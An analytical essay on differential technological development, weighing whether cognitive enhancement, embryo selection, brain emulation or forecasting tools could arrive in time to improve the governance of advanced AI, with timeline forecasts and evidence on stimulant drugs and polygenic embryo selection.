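# Differential technological development: how earlier technologies change the governance of advanced AI

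## What it means to change the order of technologies

Differential technological development is a strategy for reducing the dangers of new technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters try to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that create it, so that protection exists before the danger does. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives encryption as a clear example. A fully developed quantum computer could crack nearly all the encryption now in use, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others are working on codes that can withstand one. Those codes will be most useful if they are in place before anyone has such a computer.

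Developers can apply the strategy directly to advanced AI (AI able to do most intellectual work, including AI research, at least as well as skilled people) by putting work on safety ahead of work on capability. The strategy also has an indirect use, because some technologies that could be in use before advanced AI might change how people govern it. The main candidates are cognitive enhancement (improving how well people think, learn or judge by biological, pharmacological or technical means), other biotechnology, whole brain emulation (running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it behaves as that brain would), and tools for forecasting, for negotiation and for checking that parties keep an agreement.

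### Where the idea comes from

People practised the strategy long before it had a name. Sandberg's earliest example is the school of Mo Zi in China's Warring States period. Its members tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught threatened cities to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

The name comes from *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. Bostrom thought that in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, nobody can reliably suppress a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence the speed of each line of work and perhaps the sequence,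 so he proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He counted an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country made it.

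Bostrom's list of technologies to hurry included superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers, especially those of nanotechnology, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. By the time of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he thought an earlier arrival of machine intelligence would probably be bad, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book's fourteenth chapter. His definition of differential technological development had hardly changed, but his advice on AI had reversed. This lends some support to the complaint in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies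 to hurry and which to delay.

Meanwhile, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had widened the idea from devices to knowledge. Under the name "differential intellectual progress", they recommended that work on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of AI safety outpace work on AI capability. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extended this to education, social science and institutions for cooperation. It gives the hypothetical example of medieval people who developed technology so fast that they were close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but could hardly have made up for the centuries of learning they had skipped. On this view, a society's safety depends on how much wisdom it has at each level of technical power, so growth that raises both at once may leave it no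 safer.

The academic version came later and took climate policy as its model, since governments had already promoted low-emission technologies to limit the harm from fossil fuels. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues proposed applying the same approach to synthetic biology and AI. Their claims grew more modest over successive versions. In 2022 they put forward a "responsible innovation principle". In a December 2023 revision, subtitled "An innovation governance consideration", they described the approach as one lens for generating policy options, which would then need a fuller assessment. Their peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name. In every version, the approach required that somebody be able to foresee or identify what a technology will do, and that somebody be able to alter its timing. They found that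 both conditions are "sometimes viable".

### Why order matters even if everything arrives in the end

Scientists whose funding is under threat often reply that a feasible technology will be developed anyway, so a cut in one country achieves nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom stated this idea precisely as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the subject on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the conjecture.

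The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight or gene editing, not particular machines. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even some fairly simple ones will never exist. He supports the claim about capabilities with examples of ideas that took a long time to achieve. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before the helicopter, and J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1923 about genetic engineering for human health, which doctors now practise in a few forms. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who collects them starts from things that people did build.

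A better argument is the unilateralist's curse, which applies wherever one actor alone can bring about a result for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology would do more harm than good, and that each of *n* laboratories, judging for itself, has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40 per cent with ten laboratories and about 92 per cent with fifty. Sharing information or deciding jointly would lower these chances. Sandberg adds that protective technology can benefit in the same way, since one funder who sees its value can pay for it while all the others hesitate. A harmful technology that one funder mistakes for a protective one will benefit equally.

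National interest adds to the pressure. In a footnote to the same discussion, Bostrom imagines a technology that brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to the world. A government that believes the harm will happen whatever it does may as well take the benefit, and if every government reasons this way, the harm does happen. Bostrom also observes that researchers use the futility argument selectively. They hardly ever ask a minister to withhold new money on the ground that colleagues abroad would do the work anyway.

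Even if the conjecture is true, it does not specify when a technology will appear. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. The workshops of his own time could probably have made the parts, so something other than physics or engineering skill delayed the machine for more than a century and a half. Bostrom concluded that it matters when a technology appears, who develops it and in what circumstances, and that funding and other policies can affect all of these. It is harder to say how far anyone can do this deliberately.

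The order in which technologies arrive has lasting effects because each one changes the society that receives the next. An early technology attracts investment and users, and its makers often set the standards that later products have to meet. It also shapes public attitudes, and the laws that legislators write for it may govern its successors. To show how much order could matter, Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why they could not have, and he believes they would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. The better order would have made this possible, but the voyagers would still have had to share the vaccines.

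### State risk, step risk and coupling

Whether delay is good or bad depends on the kind of risk. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as people remain in a dangerous condition, such as living in a house with faulty wiring. A *step risk* comes from going through a particular event, such as an operation, and postponing the event does not in itself change the risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk, because a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is *r*, the chance that it happens within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ. At 1 per cent a year, this is 9.6 per cent over ten years and almost 40 per cent over fifty.

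The arrival of advanced AI is perhaps the clearest step risk among the dangers that humans create. Whether it is safer to delay a step risk depends on what people do with the time and what else may go wrong meanwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that advanced AI arriving now would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, that a successful arrival would end all the other dangers, and that those dangers amount to 1 per cent a year. A ten-year delay would then lower the total risk only if preparation during those years brought the risk from AI below about 11.5 per cent. Delaying AI so that another technology can come first therefore exposes the world to other dangers for longer, and the other technology has to reduce the risk from AI by enough to make up for this. By the reading group's account, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk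 of AI itself.

*Technology coupling* occurs when progress on one technology makes another more likely or brings it sooner. Smartphone makers drove down the price of small cameras, motion sensors and batteries, so hobby drone companies could buy these parts cheaply. In AI, the standard worry is about whole brain emulation. Researchers who are learning to copy a brain may well learn enough to build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing any particular person's brain. A funder who supported emulation as a safer route to machine intelligence could therefore hasten neuromorphic AI, the less safe route. *Superintelligence 27* lists this among the main reasons for doubt about promoting emulation.

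### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues sort protective technologies by how they act on the dangerous one. A *safety technology* modifies it. For example, permissive action links, which the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s, are locks that reduce the chance of accidental or unauthorised use. Sandberg notes, however, that the armed forces resented the locks and were years late in fitting them, and that officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros. A *defensive technology* reduces the risk without changing the dangerous technology. A vaccine that worked against a whole class of viruses, for instance, would protect people from a laboratory's modified strain even if the laboratory changed nothing about its work.

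A *substitute technology* gives people the same benefit as another technology at less risk, as solar power does for electricity from coal. Early buyers of a substitute can make it cheaper for later ones. The price of a solar module, for example, has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped, so ten doublings cut the price to roughly a tenth of its starting level.

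Some of the technologies that might precede advanced AI fit this scheme. Sandberg counts trustworthy methods of verification as safety technologies, and one could regard brain emulation as a substitute for AI designed from scratch. Cognitive enhancement and forecasting tools fit less well, because they act on the people and organisations that deal with AI rather than changing or replacing AI systems. This makes them hard cases by Sandberg's criteria. He expects the strategy to work best where a simple technology acts directly on the problem and people can agree on whether it has worked, and less well where the effects pass through several stages or the technology has many uses. He names human enhancement among the technologies whose overall value people still dispute.

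### Three routes to the governance of AI

Any governance of advanced AI in late 2026 happens at three levels. Companies write their own policies on which systems to train and release, national and regional legislatures pass laws or leave AI unregulated, and governments have held first talks with one another. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) gave a bleak account in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* of two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical supply. He wrote that the US government had resisted the initiatives of individual states and passed the responsibility to Congress, and he saw little sign of an agreement on arms control. He gives company policies almost no weight, which is too harsh where managers follow them, though outsiders usually cannot enforce them. His account also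 implies that few binding rules exist yet, so a technology that arrives soon could still influence the rules that are adopted.

An earlier technology can change how advanced AI is governed by changing the people who make the decisions. Bostrom put "intelligence augmentation" on his 2002 list because it could make people smarter, individually and collectively. Brain emulation would be a more drastic case. If engineers emulated human brains before anyone built advanced AI by other means, large numbers of emulated researchers and officials, working faster than biological ones, could help manage the later transition to AI. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom thinks this might help because AI is probably easier to control when the gap in ability between it and its controllers is smaller. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the case for this rests on argument alone.

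The technology may change the institutions through which people make decisions rather than the people themselves. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, has already held forecasting tournaments in which participants assign probabilities to future events and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. Carl Shulman, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, proposed such tournaments and "science courts", in which experts would argue a disputed technical question before judges, to improve how large institutions react to AI. A ministry that knew which forecasters had been right before could give their warnings more weight than those of the loudest adviser. The essay cautions that better forecasting would indirectly speed up technology in general, and that armed forces might use it to accelerate an arms race. Tournaments have identified good forecasters, but it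 is an assumption that ministers would act on the forecasts.

Lastly, a technology can give the same people in the same institutions new options. Clancy, in *when technology goes bad*, gives the examples of satellite surveillance and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. A health agency that tests sewage may learn of an outbreak before patients report to hospitals, and so respond earlier. Clancy argues more generally that technical progress helps those who restrain harmful technology, because well-intentioned inventors can work openly while malicious ones have to hide. His argument is about democracies, where officials answer to the public, and it applies poorly to a state that uses the same tools against its critics. For AI, the equivalent would be a way for one government to check what another was running in its data centres. Two governments that distrust each other have little reason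 to sign a limit on AI training that neither can check, and this technology could make such a limit possible.

### What an assessor has to ask

A foundation deciding whether to fund one of these technologies for its effect on AI should first ask whether the relevant people could be using it before advanced AI arrives. If not, the remaining questions hardly matter for this purpose. If so, the foundation needs to estimate how large the effect would be, since a drug that slightly improves concentration and a procedure that greatly raises intelligence are both enhancements but call for quite different judgements. It then has to ask whether the effect would improve governance, because an able official can pursue a reckless policy more effectively than a mediocre official can.

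The next factor is coupling, the possibility that the same technology helps AI researchers at least as much as it helps those who regulate them. It could then bring advanced AI sooner and leave regulators less time to benefit from it. With even rough estimates of these effects, the foundation can weigh the gains against the harms, including the state risks that accumulate if AI comes later. It must also ask whether its grant would change when anything is developed, or would only pay for work that someone else would have done in the same year.

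## Judging whether a technology will arrive in time to matter

Whether a technology could be in use before advanced AI depends on when it would first affect governance and when advanced AI is likely to arrive. A working prototype may come decades before any effect on governance.

### Four delays before any effect

Before a technology can affect how advanced AI is governed, researchers have to develop a version that works, regulators have to approve it where the law requires, and people have to adopt it. Users then need time to learn to rely on it. For *reprogenetics* (reproductive technology that lets parents choose or change parts of a future child's genome), the equivalent delay is the time the children take to grow up. The tool or the enhanced people must then reach the institutions and positions that matter for AI.

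These delays can be short for software. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. About a year earlier, researchers found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a new law would change crime rates, which are the kind ministers most need answered. A ministry would also want a record of accuracy before it relied on the software, and building one takes time because a forecast about next year can't be scored for a year.

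A drug or brain implant that greatly raised adult intelligence would take much longer, because nobody has yet shown a method that works. Each experiment might last months or years, because a person may need that long to develop new ways of thinking and because practice alone raises scores on repeated tests. The research could take decades unless somebody paid for many experiments in parallel. Regulators would then have to accept the risks of brain surgery or powerful drugs for healthy people. But researchers and officials who already hold the relevant posts could use the method themselves, so the last delay would almost disappear.

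Developers of reprogenetics can learn which genes matter from people already alive, so they can improve the method without waiting for one group of children to grow up. Fertility clinics could add the new steps to the IVF they already offer. But it would take 20 to 25 years before the children could work as researchers, and longer before many of them held senior office.

The table gives rough assumptions, in years. The low total for reprogenetics applies if approval runs alongside development and a new graduate can already make a difference.

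| | Development | Approval and adoption | Maturation | Reaching positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting software | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1 | 0–2 | 1–5 |
| New drug or implant | 5–20 | 5–10 | 1–3 | 0–2 | 11–35 |
| Reprogenetics | 5–10 | 0–5 | 20–25 | 0–20 | 25–60 |

### When forecasters expect advanced AI

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team without AI. The update also put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Such AI would outperform the leading human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard than advanced AI has to meet.

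Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent research organisation, spent eleven weeks investigating how the AI company Anthropic uses its own models in research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of AI capability had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 per cent.

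Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The forecasters extrapolated in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but several of the methods rely on the same recent trends at one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees that forecasts should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

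The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a much longer forecast. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify, a system must be on sale, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction, gave a median of 2047.

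The panel answered before METR published its findings, and it may be too cautious. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both groups had already underestimated progress on three AI tests. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best AI at the end of the year to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already credited a model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. These benchmark errors suggest that 2050 is somewhat late, though they don't show how wrong the panel is about entire occupations.

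Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus fall between these two. Their median answer to *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2033 in late February 2026, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. According to the wiki, a system qualifies if it passes a hard Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), assembles a complicated model car, and reaches set scores in tests of academic knowledge and programming. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the robotics requirement could delay the date until after AI can do most office work. But a system might also meet every criterion and still be unable to carry out a long project or produce a new scientific idea.

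The gap between 2027 and 2050 is therefore partly a difference in definitions. AI might take over AI research years before a panel agreed that it could do every desk job at an acceptable price. The earlier event may matter more for governance, because companies could use that AI to build its successors. The forecasts are also unstable. In February 2025 the Metaculus median was April 2030, and it moved three years further away in about twelve months. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher recently moved the other way, from about 2030 to 2027.

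### A worked example for reprogenetics

Suppose researchers need 5 to 10 years from 2026 to develop reprogenetics that substantially raises intelligence, and the first children need another 20 to 25 years to grow up and finish their education. The technology would then first affect governance between 2051 and 2061.

On the long forecast, the chance that AGI is still absent in a given year is 1 − 0.8 × *F*, where *F* is the panel's conditional probability that it has arrived by then. This gives 60 per cent in 2050 (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) and 40 per cent in 2065. A straight line between these points gives about 59 per cent in 2051 and 45 per cent in 2061. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

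Extending the short forecast to 2051 and 2061 requires a further assumption. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland belongs, Brendan Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. The chance that it is still absent thus falls from 40 to 20 per cent in five years. If that chance kept halving every five years, it would be about 2 per cent in 2051 and 0.5 per cent in 2061. The chance that advanced AI is still absent should be higher, because advanced AI is a higher standard than an automated coder, but the group has since moved to earlier dates, which lowers it. If the chance halved only every ten years after 2035, because current methods had stalled, the figures would be about 7 and 3 per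 cent.

| Year of first effect | AI still absent, short forecast | AI still absent, long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2041 | 9% | 76% |
| 2051 | 2% | 59% |
| 2061 | 0.5% | 45% |
| 2071 | 0.1% | 37% |

Moving the first effect from 2061 to 2051 would raise the chance that it comes before advanced AI from 45 to 59 per cent on the long forecast, but by less than two percentage points on the short one. Funding could not move it from 2051 to 2041, because only five of the 25 years leading up to 2051 are development and the rest are childhood and education. If development would otherwise take 20 years, a grant that halved that time would move the first effect from 2071 to 2061 and raise the chance from 37 to 45 per cent on the long forecast.

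Even these dates are early for an effect on governance, because they mark when the enhanced people would start work as new graduates. If they needed another 15 years to reach senior posts, the effect would come between 2066 and 2076. The long forecast gives only a 34 to 39 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.

### Whether uncertainty rescues slow methods

Supporters of reprogenetics reply that nobody knows enough about when advanced AI will arrive to dismiss a slow method. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it does not yet exist, it will probably arrive within 14 years, but the chance that it is still absent is about 13 per cent after 40 years (0.95⁴⁰) and about 8 per cent after 50. Moving a solution from year 50 to year 40 would therefore raise the chance that it is in place before AI by about 5 percentage points. With a 10 per cent chance each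 year, the gain is still about 1 percentage point, which is a great deal if the alternative is human extinction.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is an upper limit. The gain equals the reduction in extinction risk only if AI arriving in those ten years was certain to be fatal and the enhanced people were certain to prevent this. The calculation also assumes a constant yearly chance of AI arriving, for simplicity. Someone who thinks current methods are about to succeed should expect a higher chance in the next few years and, if those methods fail, a lower one afterwards.

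Supporters also give reasons to doubt the short forecasts. They argue that AI systems have acquired most of their skills by imitating human work, need far more examples than people do, and rarely produce good new concepts. They add that AI assistance speeds up coding more than it speeds up the research that still limits progress. METR reported that overall progress had accelerated, which weakens this last point. However, it measured progress by benchmark scores, which may be a poor measure of progress in producing new concepts.

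An assessor who is unsure between the forecasts can combine them. A weight of 80 per cent on the short forecast and 20 per cent on the long one gives a chance of about 13 per cent that advanced AI will still be absent in 2051. Almost 12 of those 13 percentage points come from the long forecast, so the supporters' reply depends on taking that forecast seriously. A 13 per cent chance could justify a modest grant to a neglected field with large potential benefits, but it would be a poor basis for a plan that has to work.

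Critics conclude that reprogenetics is at best a hedge, and that money meant to reduce the danger from AI should go mainly to AI safety. They suggest that safe AI could develop human enhancement later. That is a sensible way to obtain enhancement, but it would come too late to help with the arrival of AI. Supporters answer that if advanced AI is five years away, hardly anything will change the outcome, so effort should go to scenarios in which AI arrives later. That conclusion does not follow if software that people could use within five years would help.

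### A slowdown, or faster biology

The short forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, so an agreement to slow development would change the comparison. The AI Futures Project has proposed one called "Plan A". Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report, describes it as using global regulation to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even if the plan fully succeeded, superintelligence would still arrive 11 years before the earliest date in the reprogenetics example. The extra decade would be more than enough time to develop software, and might be enough for a drug or implant whose development went well.

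Reprogenetics would need a pause in AI development of about 25 years, or one that lasted until AI met some standard of safety. Its supporters say that a pause needs a purpose, and that bringing a lasting solution forward by a year is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Either would shorten the gap between the end of the pause and the solution's arrival by a year, but an 11-year gap would still be ten years long. A long pause also looks politically difficult. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary global slowdown, while the head of Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

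AI might also shorten the delays in biology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It predicts the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. People and their institutions would be especially hard to speed up.

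AI could shorten the laboratory work in reprogenetics but would do little to shorten childhood. Even if the technology were developed instantly, its first effect would still come between 2046 and 2051. AI could speed up a drug or implant more, since the longest delay there may be finding a method, although researchers would still have to observe volunteers over time. In either case, AI that could compress decades of biological research into a few years would already be advanced AI or close to it, so the greatest help would come when little time remained to use it.

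### What AI may change before AGI

So far the comparison has treated the arrival of AI as a single event. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that less capable AI could transform parts of society first, and that the order of these changes should affect what people prepare for. It illustrates this with three possible paths.

In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Governments and other institutions would then be much as they are today when superintelligent AI arrived. People who expected this path would prepare to automate AI safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown during the critical period. They could leave most other problems until superintelligent AI could help. On the earlier estimates, a new enhancement method would arrive too late,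 and only tools already in use would matter.

On the *turbocharged economy* path, AI takes on larger and larger tasks and raises growth in many industries before an intelligence explosion. Research speeds up but still needs people. Society learns by trial and error to manage AI agents of roughly human ability, while some people become enormously rich and many others lose their jobs. Forethought recommends preparing laws and technical systems for such agents, and protecting the balance of power and the legitimacy of liberal governments. This path most favours drugs and implants, because biology would advance while human researchers and officials still mattered.

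On the *epistemics first* path, AI becomes part of how people ordinarily find information, make decisions and coordinate. People using good systems would understand their situation better than anyone can now, and large groups might be able to deliberate or reach agreements in ways they can't today. People should then plan for ambitious coordination and rely less on today's decision-making processes. They should also find ways to measure which systems deserve trust, since AI built into everyday platforms could mislead millions of people. The success of AI forecasters is some evidence that the technical side of this path is under way, but it doesn't show that institutions are using the forecasts.

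Forethought questions the case for planning only for the silent explosion. Some people favor this because they think AGI matters far more than anything before it, but Forethought thinks their case also depends on at least one of two further beliefs. The first is that AGI will come too quickly for weaker AI to spread and change much. Forethought answers that existing systems already seem close to being able to cause large changes, that technology rarely advances in big jumps, and that people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. The second is that preparation achieves most on the silent path, because few others would be working on the problem. Forethought accepts that neglect can make work more valuable, but sees similar opportunities on other paths and doubts that people today are well placed to help on the silent one. Only people working now can shape the earliest changes,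 even though others can work on later ones when they come.

Forethought calls the case for planning only around a silent explosion fragile rather than clearly wrong, and the events of 2026 support that caution. According to The Indian Express, the acceleration at Anthropic came from models the company had not released. AI research could therefore speed up inside a company before the public or government had comparable tools, as it would in a silent explosion. If the forecasts of short timelines are also right, even a forecasting tool that already works may have only a year or two to reach the officials who need it.

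## Estimating how far human cognition can be enhanced

Methods of cognitive enhancement range from pills that pharmacies stock to procedures that nobody has performed on people. The methods available now have the smallest effects. Researchers usually state the effects of genetic methods in IQ points, so knowing what a point means helps when comparing these methods.

### What an IQ score measures

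An IQ test consists of tasks such as completing patterns, defining words and repeating digits backwards. The test makers compare each person's total with those of other people the same age, and rescale the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 15. A gain of 15 points would move an average person from the 50th to the 84th percentile, and a gain of 5 points would move them to the 63rd. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the shared factor general cognitive ability, or *g*.

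IQ tests don't measure honesty, persistence, knowledge of a particular field or willingness to admit a mistake, and they measure originality poorly. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) argues for enhancement on a very large scale and considers IQ a "very imperfect" but good enough proxy for problem-solving ability. He also wants more wisdom, taste and philosophical skill, which a method aimed at IQ would improve only to the extent that they correlate with it.

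IQ scores also lose their meaning at the extremes. Benson-Tilsen wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 205. He estimates that such people occur naturally about once in a trillion, or less than once in a hundred populations the size of today's combined. Nobody could calibrate a test at that level, because there is no one to compare the results with.

### Stimulant drugs

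Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and modafinil for narcolepsy. Methylphenidate slows the reabsorption of dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemicals that carry signals between neurons. How modafinil works is less clear. Many healthy students and employees take these drugs, or the related d-amphetamine, hoping to think better.

Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 studies of people who had slept normally. They expressed each effect as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They found overall effects of 0.21 for methylphenidate and 0.12 for modafinil, and none for d-amphetamine. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. Methylphenidate's largest effects were on recall (0.43) and sustained attention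 (0.42). *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, a separate analysis of 19 single-dose trials, found a similar effect for modafinil, 0.10.

An effect of 0.21 would be about three points on an IQ scale, but this comparison overstates the drug's benefit. Most of the studies tested narrow skills an hour or two after a single dose, and nobody expects the benefit to last after the drug wears off. Roberts and colleagues also left out 22 papers because they could not obtain the necessary statistics, which could have biased the average in either direction.

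One of the broader randomised trials shows how uneven the benefits are. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, assigned 48 healthy men to methylphenidate, modafinil or caffeine, and tested each man once on the drug and once on a placebo. A day after trying to learn 72 words, men in the methylphenidate group remembered an average of 20.7 when they had taken the drug and 14.1 when they had taken the placebo. Their logical reasoning, working memory and processing speed did not improve significantly. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test, but each group had about 16 men, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the pooled studies.

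Results are worse on problems that need a systematic approach. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) tested 40 adults on each of the three prescription drugs and a placebo in separate sessions. The participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They made about six more moves per attempt on methylphenidate than on the placebo, and about seven more on d-amphetamine, but each move gained them less. They were no more likely to find the best solution, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. People who had worked more productively than average on the placebo tended to drop below average on the drugs, because their choices became more random.

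*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared brain scans of 5,795 children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. Those children differed from the rest in brain regions associated with wakefulness and reward, but not in the networks that direct attention. The pattern resembled the one in children who slept longer, and stimulants appeared to cancel the effect of short sleep on school grades. The children were not assigned stimulants at random, but an experiment on five healthy adults found the same main changes in the brain.

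Kay and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which weak performers gained the most, while strong performers gained nothing or did worse, yet believed they had improved. The drugs therefore seem most useful to people who are tired, bored or starting from a low level. A well-rested scientist at the top of a difficult field is among the least likely to benefit.

### How embryo selection works

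Embryo selection takes place during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for a few days before transferring one to the womb. A laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and the parents can then choose which embryo to transfer. Clinics have long used this method to avoid diseases caused by a single gene. Selecting for intelligence is harder because thousands of genetic variants affect it, nearly all of them only slightly.

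A *polygenic score* combines these effects into one number. Researchers collect DNA and test results from a very large group of people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with higher or lower results. To score a new person or embryo, they multiply the number of copies of each variant (0, 1 or 2) by its estimated effect and add up the products. They judge a score by the share of the trait's variance it explains, *R*², which is the square of the correlation between the score and the trait. A score that explains 5 per cent of the variance in IQ correlates with IQ at only 0.22, and one that explains 15 per cent correlates at 0.39.

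The expected gain depends on how much the predicted IQs of the available embryos differ. In the general population, the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*². Embryos from the same parents differ less, because they inherit different selections from the same two sets of genes. If the parents are no more alike genetically than two random people, the variance among their embryos is half that of the population, so the spread is

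*s* = 15 × √(*R*²/2).

Parents who choose the highest-scoring of *n* embryos can expect to gain *E*ₙ × *s* over choosing at random, where *E*ₙ is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For five embryos, *E*₅ is 1.163. With a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance, *s* is 2.37 and the gain is 2.8 points. With a score that explains 15 per cent, *s* is 4.11 and the gain is 4.8 points.

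Shulman and Bostrom (2014) used a spread of 7.5 points in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. The last column of the table reproduces their calculation, and the other two columns apply the same formula to weaker scores.

| Embryos | *E*ₙ | Gain if score explains 5% | Gain if score explains 15% | Gain if spread is 7.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
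| 10 | 1.54 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 24.3 |

A spread of 7.5 points would require a score that explained half of all variance in IQ, far more than any existing score does. The largest figures also assume hundreds of embryos, whereas an IVF cycle usually produces only a handful. Each extra embryo adds less than the one before, so going from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that selecting from ten embryos, using a score that explained a third of the variance, would gain 9 points, and the formula gives the same result.

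### What embryo selection can deliver now

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. This is close to the 2.8 points in the table for five embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent. They stressed that the result for any one child would be very uncertain. In the large families they examined, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest, and the same would be true of intelligence. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child from the best of five embryos, chosen with the weaker score, would still have roughly a 40 per cent chance of a lower IQ than a given sibling from one of the others.

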